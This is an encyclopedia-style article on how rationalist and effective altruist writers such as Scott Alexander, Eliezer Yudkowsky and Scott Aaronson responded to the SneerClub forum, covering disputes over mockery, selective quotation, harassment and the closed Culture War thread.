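# Rationalist and effective altruist responses to SneerClub and the ethics of sneering

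## What SneerClub is and how its targets first answered it, up to 2017

SneerClub is an online community that mocks rationalists, effective altruists and people who warn that artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe. It began on Reddit as the forum r/SneerClub and later expanded to awful.systems, an independent discussion site. Its targets have been answering it since the mid-2010s. Many accuse its members of bad faith, harassment and selective quotation. Some have accepted particular criticisms, and the targets disagree about whether mockery can ever be a legitimate form of criticism.

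The rationalists are a community that grew up around LessWrong, a website built on the essays of the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, and blogs such as Slate Star Codex, by the psychiatrist Scott Alexander. They want to reason better, and many worry about risk from AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and the two groups overlap. LessWrong keeps a list of the standing complaints against the rationalists. Critics have called the community a cult led by Yudkowsky. They have tied it to neoreaction, an anti-democratic political movement that both Yudkowsky and Alexander have rejected in writing. They have also scorned its interest in cryonics and AI takeover, notably on RationalWiki, a sceptics' wiki. All these complaints recur on SneerClub.

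SneerClub's founders appear to have come from r/badphilosophy, a Reddit forum for ridiculing bad philosophical arguments. Posts about the rationalists had multiplied there and on sister forums for other academic subjects, where they often did not fit, so the new forum collected them in one place. Accounts of the founding date differ, though the later dispute does not depend on it. The LessWrong Wiki's *Sneer Club* entry gives 2016, but also quotes the r/badphilosophy sidebar, which advertises SneerClub as "producing hatred of LessWrong and Yudkowsky since 2015". Whoever wrote the sidebar was closer to the founding, but a joking slogan is weak evidence for a date.

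One member told a puzzled newcomer that the forum existed to follow and mock the bad philosophy, science and politics of the rationalists. Some members were former Slate Star Codex readers who still liked the rationalists' stated aims but thought the community failed to live up to them. Others were specialists who disliked how rationalists handled their subjects. Members described the forum as left-leaning. In *Not the critic who counts*, published in November 2017, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson listed its typical targets, including Yudkowsky, Alexander, the economist Robin Hanson, the writer Julia Galef, the investor Paul Graham, Elon Musk and himself.

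The awful.systems community opened around 2023. Its moderators call the subreddit their twin, and the site has an archive of the subreddit's threads. The moderators warn visitors that the community is a "sneer club, not debate club", but make an exception for amusing debate.

### The norm of charity

The rationalists had a worked-out reason for objecting to mockery before SneerClub existed. Alexander had set it down in *In Favor of Niceness, Community, and Civilization* (2014), a reply to a Facebook acquaintance he calls Andrew Cord. Cord had ridiculed the rationalists for treating politics as a debate rather than a war, and wanted his own side to use whatever weapons worked. Alexander took this to include lies, insults and silencing people. He pointed out that Cord would then have no grounds for complaint if somebody won the argument by spreading lies about him.

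Alexander starts his argument with violence. If Catholics kill Protestants, Protestants will kill Catholics, and both sides end up worse off than under a truce. The same happens when each side uses the government to ban the other's worship. He thinks it also happens with malicious lies, but there no government enforces the truce. He describes two ways a truce can hold anyway. People who cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate back, as in the game-theory strategy tit for tat, can form a community that does better than its rivals, and newcomers then join on the community's terms. Other truces seem to arise by themselves and survive as long as people punish the occasional defector. He admits he cannot fully explain these, and calls them "divine grace".

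Alexander also writes that he once had a low opinion of transgender people, but his mistake did little damage because he believed in leaving people alone and defending their rights. He argues that people who allow themselves to be nasty to the wicked do far more harm when they are wrong about who is wicked. He concedes that the policy needs some civilisation to be in place already, since Jews who resisted the Nazis without violence did not have a good record of success.

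Alexander's essay ends with a rule against lies, insults and harassment, even in the service of a good cause. A forum devoted to sneering breaks the rule against insults openly. Whether its members also lie or harass people is a separate question of fact, but the essay groups the three offences together, which makes it easy to assume that a forum guilty of one is guilty of the others. *For Civilization and Against Niceness* (Gabriel Alfour, 2023) makes a related objection, that Alexander conflated breaking the norms of civilisation with merely being unpleasant. Alexander's own moderation has been looser than the essay. The comment policy on his later blog, Astral Codex Ten, set out in *Comments / Register Of Bans*, allows angry or sarcastic comments if they are both true and necessary. By that standard a sneer can be acceptable, and the first test is whether it is accurate.

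The essay also compares Alexander's community to a walled garden. He saves his anger for people inside it who break the rules and would mostly ignore outsiders such as creationists and neo-Nazis, on the principle "haters gonna hate". SneerClub's members were hard to classify as insiders or outsiders, since some of them had been regular readers.

### Yudkowsky's comment on sneer clubs

SneerClub took its name from a comment by Yudkowsky, one of its targets, about a kind of group he called a "Sneer Club". He wrote the comment before the subreddit existed, to explain why some fan-fiction readers were hostile to his novel *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR), in which Harry applies scientific thinking to magic. The subreddit's founders put the comment in their sidebar, and the LessWrong Wiki reproduces it.

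Yudkowsky describes a sneer club as a group of people who enjoy getting together to pick on designated targets. He expects such clubs to attract people high in "Dark Triad" traits, psychologists' term for narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. He calls them bullies and says their reward is the feeling of landing a good hit on the target among others who are doing the same and congratulating each other. He thinks this is true even when the club is right about its target. Yudkowsky is an atheist, and he writes that a club for sneering at religious people will attract damaged people even though God does not exist.

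He then describes how such a club spreads. His best guess is that RationalWiki began by sneering at homeopathy, and that its members then decided they were clever enough to write about everything else, including the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics. Dark Lord Potter, a forum for grim and adult Harry Potter stories, turned on HPMOR because an outsider's book had won acclaim without being dark, which threatened the members' standing as the elite. He thinks that in both cases people who talk about science or probability look snooty, and snooty nerds seem to deserve a put-down.

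Yudkowsky marked most of these steps as guesses, with phrases such as "I expect" and "I suspect", and he gave no evidence about the personality of anyone in the groups he named. The larger gap is that the comment explains critics entirely by their motives and tests none of their claims. His example of religion shows why that matters. If a club of bullies can be right that God does not exist, then showing that critics are bullies leaves open whether they are right about HPMOR, quantum mechanics or AI. (Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, later proposed a theory of sneering that puts more weight on how online forums develop.)

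Some LessWrong users read the founders' choice of sidebar text as a sincere declaration by people who are happy to be bullies. A SneerClub moderator replied that the forum quotes Yudkowsky sarcastically. The sarcastic reading fits a forum that jokes about everything else, but someone who has just been mocked in a thread may see little difference.

*Typical Sneer Fallacy*, a LessWrong post by a physicist, is named for the mistake of ignoring sincere and accurate criticism because it looks like pure malice. Its example is Yudkowsky's response to su3su2u1, a pseudonymous former physicist who had written a long and unkind series of reviews of HPMOR. Yudkowsky called the scientific criticisms fake. As quoted by a commenter, he reasoned that nobody could honestly find errors in every chapter, so a reviewer who was inventing most of them was probably inventing all of them.

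That is a defensible rule for deciding what to read, but it seems to have failed here. One disputed point concerned a passage linking the conservation of energy to unitarity, the rule in quantum mechanics that keeps the probabilities of all outcomes adding up to one. Several physicists told Yudkowsky that violating conservation of energy does not violate unitarity in the way Harry supposes. The physicist behind *Typical Sneer Fallacy* agreed with them and reported that Yudkowsky eventually conceded he might have misunderstood. One commenter still thought Yudkowsky was basically correct, and called su3su2u1's approach sneering because it replaced his meaning with the nearest error. Others had no objection to ridicule but thought that a critic who buries one good point under many weak ones should expect to lose readers. Both sides have some force. The point about unitarity was good, although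 the reviews' tone made it easier to miss.

### "Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls"

In April 2017 Alexander answered critics of the rationalists in general with a Slate Star Codex post, *Yes, We Have Noticed The Skulls*. The economists Tyler Cowen and Noah Smith and the writer Will Wilkinson had all recently commented on the movement. The post treats much of the criticism as stale. Alexander writes that if he had to imitate an annoying person who had never read any economics, he would complain that economists assume everyone is perfectly rational and that they failed to predict the housing crash. He argues that it would be strange if everyone knew these objections except economists, and that economists mostly came up with them while replacing older theories, before the public picked them up.

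He also gives an example from psychiatry, his own profession. People accuse psychiatrists of electroshocking patients into submission, but he writes that modern electroconvulsive therapy is safe and very effective, and that doctors rarely use it because of the stereotype. A familiar criticism can be the opposite of the truth because its targets have heard it so often that they have overreacted.

Alexander thinks that rationalists are in the same position. Critics tell them that nobody is perfectly rational, that expertise matters, that earlier attempts to rebuild society on rational lines ended in disaster, and that people need emotions as well as logic. He replies that members of the community prefer to call themselves "aspiring" rationalists, that many keep public lists of their past mistakes, and that about a fifth of those over 30 in its last survey had PhDs. He had also reviewed books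 on how earlier movements of this kind went wrong. The skulls in his title stand for those failures, which he says rationalists have already noticed. He grants that some of the criticisms were fair in the early days of LessWrong, and that the community is almost certainly making horrendous mistakes now, though he expects them to be new ones.

The first commenter, Ashley Yakeley, objected that Alexander was attacking a straw man. Yakeley read Wilkinson as complaining that getting the right answer to everything is usually the wrong goal, which the post doesn't address. Alexander replied that he had answered Wilkinson directly on Twitter, and that people in the same threads really were making the weak criticisms, one of them with a picture of Spock. That is a fair defence of writing about weak arguments, but it leaves his answer to the stronger ones in a Twitter thread that most readers of the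 post would never see.

Another commenter distinguished what rationalists do from what they have discussed and know about. Alexander's evidence is mostly of the second sort. It shows that rationalists have talked about overconfidence, but it is much weaker evidence that they are now less overconfident than other people. Alexander answers the charge of being a religion in one line, saying that rationalists are no more a religion than anything else is. Commenters pressed him on this. One recalled that some rationalists had worn robes and chanted songs, deliberately borrowing from religion, and thought they had lost the right to complain about the comparison. Another argued more carefully that rationalism rests on a close-knit subculture, so its strange claims may come from that subculture's customs and owe little to reason. The post does not mention SneerClub, nor does it discuss neoreaction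 or AI, two of the subjects that drew the most scorn there.

### "Not the critic who counts"

Aaronson, a quantum computing theorist, was the first of the three to write at length about SneerClub itself. He had found it through a link from Alexander. His post first discussed another website, "Stop Timothy Gowers! !!!", where a mathematician who had long used the name "sowa" attacked Gowers, a Fields Medalist, for a style of mathematics that values concrete problems as much as grand theory. Aaronson thought sowa and SneerClub had much in common.

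Aaronson first accuses SneerClub of selective quotation. He writes that it seizes on a sentence, tears it from its context, and distorts it until a nerd looks like a right-wing villain. He gives two examples. In the first, a character in a Yudkowsky story remarks that another character seems to have no reason to be in the story, and SneerClub concludes that Yudkowsky is a fascist who sees no reason for people unlike himself to exist. In the second, rationalists who spend a lot of effort arguing against neoreactionaries are suspected of being neoreactionaries because they talk to them at all. If these accounts are accurate, both are clearly misrepresentations. However, Aaronson quotes no SneerClub thread for either example and retells both in a comic style, so a reader cannot tell how much of the exaggeration is his.

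He then asks how a neutral observer could decide between the two camps, given that each thinks itself the side of light, and he suggests looking at what else they write. Gowers's blog is full of mathematics, including some that Gowers is still struggling to understand, while sowa never explains a beautiful result of the kind he says he prefers. Aaronson likewise learns something from Slate Star Codex even when he disagrees with it. He had hoped to find a discussion of AI itself somewhere among the insults on SneerClub, but he writes that this "never happens." He wanted people there to discuss whether minds vastly smarter than ours are possible, what principle rules them out if they are not, and what such a mind would want.

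A commenter thought the comparison was harsh on sowa, who had wanted to stay anonymous and could hardly do so while writing about his own research. The "never" would not be accurate for SneerClub in later years. In one later thread, a visitor who was considering a career in AI safety got a serious reply from a member. The member argued that human intelligence may be a bundle of trade-offs with no single quantity to maximise, that a clever machine might still lose to human numbers and logistics, and that rationalists invent their probabilities of disaster. These arguments answer questions Aaronson wanted discussed, but they came up because an outsider asked in earnest, which suggests that the forum did not usually discuss them.

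Aaronson next compares SneerClub to RoastMe, a Reddit forum where people post photographs of themselves and invite strangers to insult them. He writes that after reading enough of these, one notices that the forum can roast anyone, however beautiful or interesting, and the insults lose much of their power. Similarly, he thinks that once someone is on SneerClub's list of enemies, its members would sneer at anything that person said. He imagines saying that it is a nice day and getting a tirade about all the marginalised people for whom it is not. He found this liberating, because there is no point in trying to appease people whom nothing will satisfy.

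The reasoning is sound but limited. If SneerClub would mock someone whatever that person wrote, its mockery is no evidence about what they wrote. But when a member quotes a passage and names an error in it, anyone can check the claim, and it may be correct even if the member would have been rude anyway. The comparison also ignores consent, since people on RoastMe ask to be mocked. And Aaronson invented the nice-day tirade, so it illustrates his impression of the forum but isn't evidence for it.

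The post ends with Aaronson resolving to criticise less and explain more. He says there may be some truth in calling the physicist Richard Feynman a self-aggrandising chauvinist, but writing this does not raise the writer above Feynman. He recalls that Ray Monk's biography of Bertrand Russell quotes Russell's letters to show how badly he behaved, but the letters charm the reader anyway. Aaronson hoped to write well enough that his own words would do the same when hostile critics quoted them. He admitted that he kept browsing SneerClub although it depressed him. He gave up the habit only later, as he explained in *De-sneering my life*.

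The sharpest objections came from Eli Schiff, a commenter who had written about criticism on his blog and had never heard of SneerClub. Schiff called the post "incredibly anti-critical". He argued that harsh criticism is central to the pursuit of knowledge, and that the post's title, taken from a Theodore Roosevelt speech praising the man in the arena, disparages critics as such. He thought it a fallacy to treat critics as lesser than the people they criticise. He also asked what had become of steelmanning, the rationalist practice of answering the best version of an opponent's view.

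Aaronson replied that he was fine with harsh criticism of ideas, especially when the critic uses the idea as a starting point for something better. He said sneering was "almost by definition" the opposite of that useful kind of criticism. He added that he had hoped for good jokes about people he knew but had found almost none.

Schiff agreed about the jokes and said he mostly disagreed with SneerClub's framing. But he argued that criticism need not be constructive or useful to its target, and that sneering has its place just as mockery has in satire. He said one could even call Aaronson's post a sneer at his critics for falling short of a decorum he happened to favour. Schiff was glad the forum existed, since someone there might yet produce a substantive critique. Aaronson did not respond to the point about satire, and he had assumed what Schiff was disputing when he wrote "almost by definition".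 Schiff's charge that the post was itself a sneer is weaker. The post does mock, and one of its targets is a tirade Aaronson made up, but it also gives reasons that Schiff could answer one by one.

In his last reply, Aaronson said he would gladly read any substantive critique the sneerers produced, but that people who criticise a field seriously tend to interest the thoughtful people in it and soon more or less join it. This had happened to him with the rationalists, and to some sceptics of quantum computing with that field. Schiff observed that this made him an "outsider-insider". Aaronson's point also gives a second explanation for the lack of substance he had complained of: if the rationalists absorb their serious critics, a forum of people who remain outside will have few of them, whatever the character of its members.

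## Harassment, selective quotation and the Culture War thread, 2018 to 2019

By 2018 much of the quarrel had shifted from what rationalist writers published to what strangers posted on r/slatestarcodex, a Reddit forum for readers of Alexander's blog and named after it. SneerClub regularly took material from the forum's Culture War thread, a weekly discussion of divisive politics. In *RIP Culture War Thread*, published on 22 February 2019, Alexander explained why the thread had closed. He wrote that people had harassed him over it until he had a nervous breakdown, and he defended the thread against the charge that the far right dominated it.

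### How the thread closed

A reader of the blog, not Alexander, had set up the forum. Arguments about Trump, race and gender began to take it over, so the moderators confined them to a single thread that everyone else could skip. The thread grew into a community of its own, with thousands of comments a week, some from people who had never heard of the blog. Alexander was an honorary moderator and admits he rarely read it.

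He thinks the thread had the usual flame wars but also some discussions that were hard to find anywhere else, such as socialist arguments for and against open borders. He quotes nine participants who thought the thread was worth having, though several of them concede serious faults, including racist posts. The nine include no one who had given up on the thread.

The moderators removed spam, slurs and abuse, but some people still argued politely for views that most readers find repellent. Alexander believes that such people are the real reason newspapers have closed their comment sections. Moderators who apply a fair rule have no grounds for deleting a polite manifesto, but anyone who dislikes the site can use the manifesto to discredit all of it. Alexander doubts that deleting it anyway would help, because the site's enemies would move on to the next most offensive opinion.

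Around October 2018, as some friends urged him to shut down the Culture War thread, Scott Alexander asked the moderators about moving it to a forum unconnected with his blog. One moderator, who taught at a college, feared he could lose his job if the thread stayed connected to the blog. Others replied that most comments were inoffensive and that nobody should give in to terrorists. The leading moderators and other stakeholders voted 5–4 to remove the thread, and working out the details took three more months. Its supporters then opened a new forum, r/TheMotte, where the top post had 4,243 comments after a week.

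### The harassment allegations

Alexander describes several kinds of attack. People wrote to him on Twitter to shame him as a Nazi, and told others who linked to his blog that they were supporting Nazism. When his light-hearted post about mathematics and eating corn did well on a maths forum, somebody warned readers that it came from a neo-Nazi site, and the resulting argument ended all discussion of the maths. (Alexander is Jewish, lost distant relatives in the Holocaust and nearly always votes Democrat.) People found his real name, which he kept off the blog, and posted it on Twitter, some from accounts made for the purpose. Others told his friends to drop him. Somebody offered money for information that could discredit him. One person called the clinic where he worked, pretended to be a patient and tried to get him fired.

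He does not say who did any of this. He does say that the mocking subreddit existed to insult him and the thread's participants, had over 2,000 readers, and put up a post "declaring victory" when the thread closed. He takes that post as confirmation that the thread was one of the main causes of the attacks. The post shows that somebody there was pleased with the result, but it is not evidence that members had called his clinic or published his name.

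Alexander does not name the subreddit either, though it is almost certainly SneerClub. Aaronson, writing the same week, said that SneerClub had two thousand members and called Alexander a more central target than himself. Alexander had not always been so central. In *Where did this sub come from?*, an archived SneerClub discussion, one member said that the mockery had lately turned more towards his blog, Slate Star Codex, which had an active community on Reddit.

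A later statement by Alexander suggests that at least one of the acts did not come from SneerClub. In June 2020 he took his blog down because the New York Times planned to print his real name. In his explanation, which The Daily Wire's *New York Times Says It Will Out Blogger* quotes at length, he said that someone on an anti-psychiatry subreddit had posted a "bounty" for damaging information, and that the moderators quickly deleted the post. He also said that "dissatisfied blog readers" had called his work posing as patients. These appear to be the reward and the clinic call from the 2019 post. A dissatisfied reader could also have been a member of SneerClub, but Alexander did not make that connection.

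The only evidence for all this is Alexander's word. He avoided links and specifics because he thought trolls try harder once they know they are upsetting someone, and he apologised for making his story harder to prove. There is no particular reason to disbelieve him, and he reports that some of the moderators had similar experiences. But readers of the post cannot check how many people took part, or whether the same people did several of these things.

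During the breakdown he cut off human contact for a couple of weeks but kept working. He writes that the attacks were not objectively intolerable, that he takes criticism especially badly, and that he had other troubles at the time. His friends stood by him and he kept his job. He admits that some of the hostility came from his "own bad opinions" and bad judgment, but doesn't say which opinions. As he became more careful in his own writing, the threats and complaints were increasingly about the thread.

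Some of the criticism came from Alexander's rationalist friends, who had said that the subreddit was full of gross people. He was upset with them, though he thought they were probably honest. He also apologised to anyone who had dealt with him in recent years, because he had become "afraid, bitter, paranoid" and quick to treat people who disagreed with him as bad actors. This admission is a good reason for caution about his view of his critics' motives.

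### The Chinese robber fallacy

Alexander made his main argument about selective quotation in *Cardiologists and Chinese Robbers* (2015), before the thread closed. The essay describes the "Chinese robber fallacy", a name he borrowed from Alyssa Vance for attacking a group over a problem that other groups have just as much. It opens with a long list of real accusations against cardiologists, including needless surgery, sexual harassment and hiring a hitman to kill a rival. Alexander then says he knows of no evidence that cardiologists are worse than anybody else. He points out that China has over a billion people, so if one in a thousand were a robber, anyone who wanted to call the Chinese a nation of robbers would have a million true examples.

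TheMotte drew 4,243 comments in its first week, and the old thread also drew thousands a week. If 1% of those 4,243 comments were offensive, critics would have about 42 genuine quotations to publish. If half were offensive, critics would have more than 2,100 to choose from and could publish the same 42. A reader who sees only those 42 cannot tell 1% from 50%. The quotations show that some comments were offensive, but the reader needs a random sample or a full count to estimate the share.

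Alexander writes that his critics always made a claim about proportion, saying that homophobic, transphobic neo-Nazis dominated the thread, then the subreddit, then the whole community, and finally that he was one himself. His argument is strong against a claim about proportion. It is weaker against somebody who thinks 42 such comments a week are too many for a well-run forum, or who objects to how other participants received them. Vance's definition of the fallacy also depends on a comparison with other groups, and Alexander gave no figures for other political forums.

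### Alexander's evidence about the thread

Alexander tried to supply the missing proportions from his latest reader survey, which had asked people whether they took part in the thread. *SSC Survey Results 2019* (2019) reports 8,171 responses to the survey as a whole. Of those who took part in the thread, 51% were left of centre and 49% right of centre. About 14% were at least somewhat favourable to Trump, compared with 40% of Americans. Thirteen per cent were against homosexuality, and 9% opposed using transgender people's preferred pronouns. Seven per cent identified with the alt-right, a loose far-right movement that was strongest online. One person identified as a neo-Nazi and, as far as Alexander knew, had never posted about it.

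Few participants called themselves plain conservatives. Those on the right were more likely to be libertarians or neoreactionaries. However, the survey described neoreaction as wanting to be more like Singapore, so some people who chose that label may have had little to do with the movement.

These numbers are enough to reject the claim that the thread consisted of neo-Nazis. They are less useful for deciding whether it leaned right, because they count people, while a visitor to the thread sees comments. *Please Take The 2019 SSC Survey* invited responses from anyone who had ever read a post on Alexander's blog, and an occasional participant counted as much as someone who commented all day. Alexander already knew about this gap in 2015, when readers complained that the comments on the blog itself leaned right. He replied in *Figure/Ground Illusions* (2015) that his survey showed an even balance,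 but that he couldn't prove the median survey-taker was also the median commenter.

He also chose ten comments at random, of which four seemed neutral, three left-wing or liberal, and three conservative. Random choice is the right remedy for the Chinese robber fallacy, but ten comments are far too few. Three in ten gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7% to 65% for the true conservative share. The same proportion in a sample of 400 would have narrowed the range to about 25% to 35%, and the thread produced many times that number of comments every week.

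When someone else complained of blatant bias against transgender people, Alexander counted mentions of "transgender" in three weeks of threads and found five, none of them hostile. That is surprisingly few for a forum of that size, and if he searched only for that word, he would have missed comments that used an abbreviation or a slur.

Alexander attributes the thread's reputation to the background of his critics. He says most were liberals from the San Francisco Bay Area who had never been anywhere with a substantial right-wing presence, so an even balance looked frighteningly conservative to them. He adds that the impression may depend on whether a reader sorts the comments by newest, most controversial or most popular. The first suggestion could be true, but none of his figures test it. The second partly supports his critics, because if the thread looked more right-wing when sorted by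 popularity, participants were upvoting right-wing comments more than others.

### "De-sneering my life"

Aaronson took up the subject on 27 February in *De-sneering my life*. He had complained about SneerClub in 2017 but kept reading it for hours every week, and he lay awake wondering why two thousand people on Reddit hated him. He stopped for good a little over a month before the post. He attributes the habit to a part of him, perhaps left over from childhood bullying, that was obsessed with society's hatred of nerds and kept looking for proof of it, which he always found on SneerClub. He writes that its members mocked him for fearing this hatred while showing it themselves, like someone who lectures you on your exaggerated fear of muggers while mugging you.

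Two things helped Aaronson stop reading SneerClub. One of his most persistent attackers joined a discussion commemorating the mathematician Michael Atiyah, a few days after Atiyah's death, to insult Aaronson. He also read what SneerClub's moderators posted elsewhere on Reddit and felt more pity than fear. SneerClub's members had begged him to stop reading them. A commenter quoted one member as saying that the forum wrote about Aaronson only because he kept writing about it. Aaronson answered that its attacks on him had come first, but he would not look for the links because that would have broken his resolution.

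The post says that SneerClub's members have adopted "nastiness and bad faith as their explicit principles". A commenter objected that Aaronson had given no evidence of bad faith and should engage with the members' opinions. The objection is fair, because the insult to Atiyah is evidence of nastiness but could have been sincere. Another commenter, a former Slate Star Codex reader who had also left because of the thread, came closest to supporting the accusation of bad faith. This commenter called SneerClub's moderators and oldest members dishonest trolls who feigned concern for people after upsetting them, but thought that most of the other members were sincere. This charge is more specific than Aaronson's, but the commenter gave no examples either.

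### The readers who thought SneerClub was right

Several of Aaronson's commenters had joined SneerClub because of the Culture War thread. The most detailed account came from a commenter Aaronson addressed as "sad anon", who had loved Slate Star Codex and had spent more than two years in the thread arguing calmly against white nationalists. Sad anon wrote that the effort failed because the other side had more people and unlimited time. Liberals left because they had better things to do, and those who stayed were even more outnumbered. Sad anon then found SneerClub a relief. The commenter did not particularly blame Alexander for giving such people a platform, but did blame him for denying that the thread was biased.

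Sad anon also attacked the survey, arguing that frequent commenters differ from the people who answer surveys. To take an invented example, if 51 left-wing participants write one comment each in a week and 49 right-wing participants write three each, a survey finds them almost evenly balanced, but the right has written 147 of the 198 comments, or 74%. Sad anon's evidence of a similar imbalance was indirect, since it came from another reader's analysis of the previous year's survey, in which right-wingers outnumbered left-wingers among frequent commenters on the blog itself. Sad anon acknowledged that the blog and the subreddit were different, but said that people generally considered the subreddit further to the right. Nobody in the discussion reported running the same test on the 2019 survey, although Alexander had published the answers of about 7,000 respondents.

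Research on Facebook gives the objection some general support. *The Distorting Prism of Social Media* (2021) reports that frequent commenters are more polarised and use more toxic language than other people, and that toxic comments attract more likes. The result does not favour either side of politics, and a closely moderated Reddit thread may work differently.

The other main complaint was about upvotes. Reddit users vote comments up or down, and the votes affect which comments other people see. Sad anon linked to a calm defence of white nationalism that had won glowing praise and hardly any counterargument, and to a comment that advocated striking first against the left. Sad anon called these links "cherry-picked" but asked readers to look at the scores. The scores partly answer the Chinese robber objection, because an offensive comment needs votes from many people to score highly. But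 a critic can still pick out the highest-scoring offensive comments. Sad anon thought random samples like Alexander's were also flawed, because most comments were about nothing in particular. A better test would sample only comments that expressed a view on race, Trump or another disputed subject.

Another former participant described being worn down by people who cited the same studies every week to argue for an ethnostate, a country for one race. The commenter wrote that the rules made this worse, because calling such people white nationalists could lead to a ban. The commenter hated that SneerClub was uncharitable, but wrote that it was "finally a place that would call out a white nationalist". This is a serious problem for the norm of charity that Alexander had defended in 2014. A rule that protects sincere people from insults also protects people with repugnant aims from being described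 accurately, and other participants have to keep answering them.

Aaronson did not dismiss these accounts. He had spent some hours in the thread himself and found appalling comments, though about half the time other people were calmly arguing against them. He thought there might be some value in preserving a place where that still happened. He argued that ridicule and refusal to engage had failed to stop Hitler or Trump, but another commenter questioned the Hitler example because German elites had openly allied with him. Aaronson also wondered whether the thread's critics, like him, had sought out whatever would upset them and scrolled past the rest. That habit might explain some of their impressions of the thread, but it would not explain the scores.

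When one reader called SneerClub's members the worst kind of bullies, "the kind that are sometimes right", Aaronson agreed that they were right about Trump and 50 or 100 other left-wing beliefs. He thought they were badly wrong to act on those beliefs by abusing people such as Alexander and Yudkowsky, and suspected that their desire to bully had come before their politics. He conceded only that they were right in opinions he already shared, not in their criticisms of the rationalists.

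In April a former member of SneerClub apologised to Aaronson. This person had subscribed because it collected the worst things in the thread, and had never hated Aaronson but admired him. The figure of two thousand is therefore a poor measure of how many people hated anyone.

### Separation as a concession

Aaronson had advised Alexander four months earlier to cut his ties with the thread, and he was confident that this had been right. He argued that the thread could keep whatever value it had under another name, and that if it was mostly "a viper pit of ethnic separatists", Alexander should not want his name on it. Either way, in Aaronson's view, nobody lost the freedom to speak, SneerClub lost its best means of attacking Alexander, and third parties could see that he was willing to compromise.

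Alexander made this practical concession without accepting the criticism behind it. He still denied that the thread was heavily right-wing, and he advertised TheMotte as a "final middle-finger" to the people who had killed the thread. One of Aaronson's commenters thought this was the worst combination, because Alexander was trying to make the community larger while giving up any chance of restraining it. Another disagreed, at least about the effect on r/slatestarcodex, the forum the thread had left. This commenter had once argued against the worst posts, which felt like "arguing against a waterfall", and was now more likely to take part in the forum because the thread had gone.

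In *Live Presidential Debate Thread*, a later discussion on TheMotte's site, one participant remembered the move as a compromise that kept political talk several steps away from Alexander's identity. Another described TheMotte as leaning right, but this is weak evidence about the thread Alexander had surveyed, because a forum's membership can change a lot after a move.

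## Attempts at dialogue and the criticisms insiders accepted, 2020 to 2025

The argument about Alexander and his readers continued after the Culture War thread moved. In June 2020, when he took down his blog, Slate Star Codex, to stop the New York Times from printing his real name, several prominent effective altruists signed a petition supporting him. Someone who had worked at EA organisations for years, and had run one, objected in a post on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, and urged effective altruists to reconsider their ties to the blog.

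### The 2020 debate on the EA Forum

The author argued in numbered steps that eugenics and white supremacy are bad ideas, that even engaging with them could do great harm, and that a community that wants to improve the world should not associate with them. The author claimed that Alexander had openly supported both, and concluded that EA should distance itself from him and examine its own complicity in racism. As evidence, the author cited Alexander's remark that he liked both basic income and eugenics, neo-Nazi slogans on subreddits associated with the blog, and Alexander's praise of Charles Murray, a political scientist known for his claims about race and IQ. The author also accused the blog's community of threatening the reporter and his editor at the Times.

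The most detailed reply dealt with the threats. The author had linked to five tweets from people with few followers, none of whom was a known effective altruist. Alexander had asked his readers to be polite, and the petition and most of the letters were polite. The commenter argued that if bad behavior by a few strangers on its side is enough to condemn a group, nobody ever has to change their mind about anything. This is the same objection as Alexander's Chinese robber fallacy, but it does not show that the threats never happened.

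Other commenters looked up the remark about eugenics and found that the author had left out the middle of it. Alexander was discussing a proposal to pay a basic income to people who agreed to sterilisation. He wrote that this was too close to coercion for him, but "probably better than what we have right now." His defenders said that he supported only "liberal eugenics", in which parents may, for example, choose among embryos but nobody forces them to. The missing words change what he was recommending, but they don't make the passage harmless, because he still ranked paying poor people to be sterilised above the existing system. One commenter who did not think Alexander was a racist thought it reckless to use the word "eugenics" without explaining it, and was not surprised that others drew the worse conclusion.

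Nobody in the discussion quoted Alexander endorsing white supremacy. When a commenter pointed this out, the author replied that Alexander's personal views mattered less than the amount of white supremacist activity on forums he moderated. The author thereby gave up one of the numbered steps and was left with a weaker argument about the company Alexander kept. One commenter provided some evidence for that argument by defending eugenics and writing that Britain and America would cease to exist without white people, though a single comment cannot show how common such views were. Another commenter cited a survey in which 75% of effective altruists placed themselves on the left or centre-left and about 3% on the right or centre-right.

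Readers downvoted the post so heavily that one newcomer complained about the voting. The author found the replies exhausting and left. The author's opponents made only one concession, a procedural one, when one of them agreed that calling a blog harmful is different from calling for its censorship. The post did not mention SneerClub, although SneerClub had been making similar complaints for years.

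### Alexander's answer to the New York Times

The Times published its article in February 2021, after Alexander had left his job and revealed his name himself. Alexander answered four of the article's claims in *Statement on New York Times Article*.

The Times had written that Alexander "aligned himself" with Murray, whom it introduced as a proponent of a link between race and IQ. Alexander replied that the post in question agreed with Murray on a different subject, since both men doubted that a 55-year-old Kentucky trucker could learn to code and both favoured a basic income. The Times had also reported that he compared some feminists to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. He answered that he had meant a particular group whom he accused of bullying people until they were suicidal, and that by 2017 he had crossed the sentence out and asked people to stop using it against him.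 He said he had cited research that traced the gender imbalance in technology to girls losing interest by high school, and had written that the sexes do not differ in average ability. In response to his supposed links to right-wing figures in Silicon Valley, he said he had once exchanged about two sentences with the investor Peter Thiel at a party.

Alexander stopped just short of accusing the newspaper of lying. He compared the article to a famous summary of *The Wizard of Oz* in which a girl kills the first person she meets and then joins three strangers to kill again. The summary is accurate, so it illustrates selective quotation well. His complaint about Murray is the strongest of the four, because the post he quotes concerns poverty and explicitly declines to attribute all class differences to heredity. But it shows only that the Times chose a bad source for its insinuation. He called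 Murray's views on race offensive and the implied agreement a falsehood, but did not set out his own view of the question. He also said that the Times had misrepresented him in retaliation for his protest. He based this on a warning from unnamed people "in the know", which is weak evidence of a newspaper's motives.

### The LessWrong experiment

After the Times article, a LessWrong user tried to get the two sides to talk. The user asked LessWrong readers what one key thing they would tell SneerClub's members to bridge the "worldview gap", and asked SneerClub the reverse. The user wanted answers to be painfully earnest and free of jargon, but allowed them to be condescending. A SneerClub moderator soon shut down the discussion there, and the LessWrong post was eventually retracted.

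Several LessWrong users thought the attempt was hopeless. One wrote that most SneerClub members were bullies seeking status, so "conflict theory" described them better than "mistake theory", meaning that the two sides were in a fight that clearer explanations would not end. The same commenter still offered an answer for any sincere member, arguing that conventional wisdom has been embarrassingly wrong in every earlier age, so it would be a strange coincidence if ours were the first to get everything right. The commenter also promised to reconsider if a SneerClub member posted an interesting critique on LessWrong. The offer was fair, but it was a poor test of sincerity because people who expect contempt on a site have little reason to write for it.

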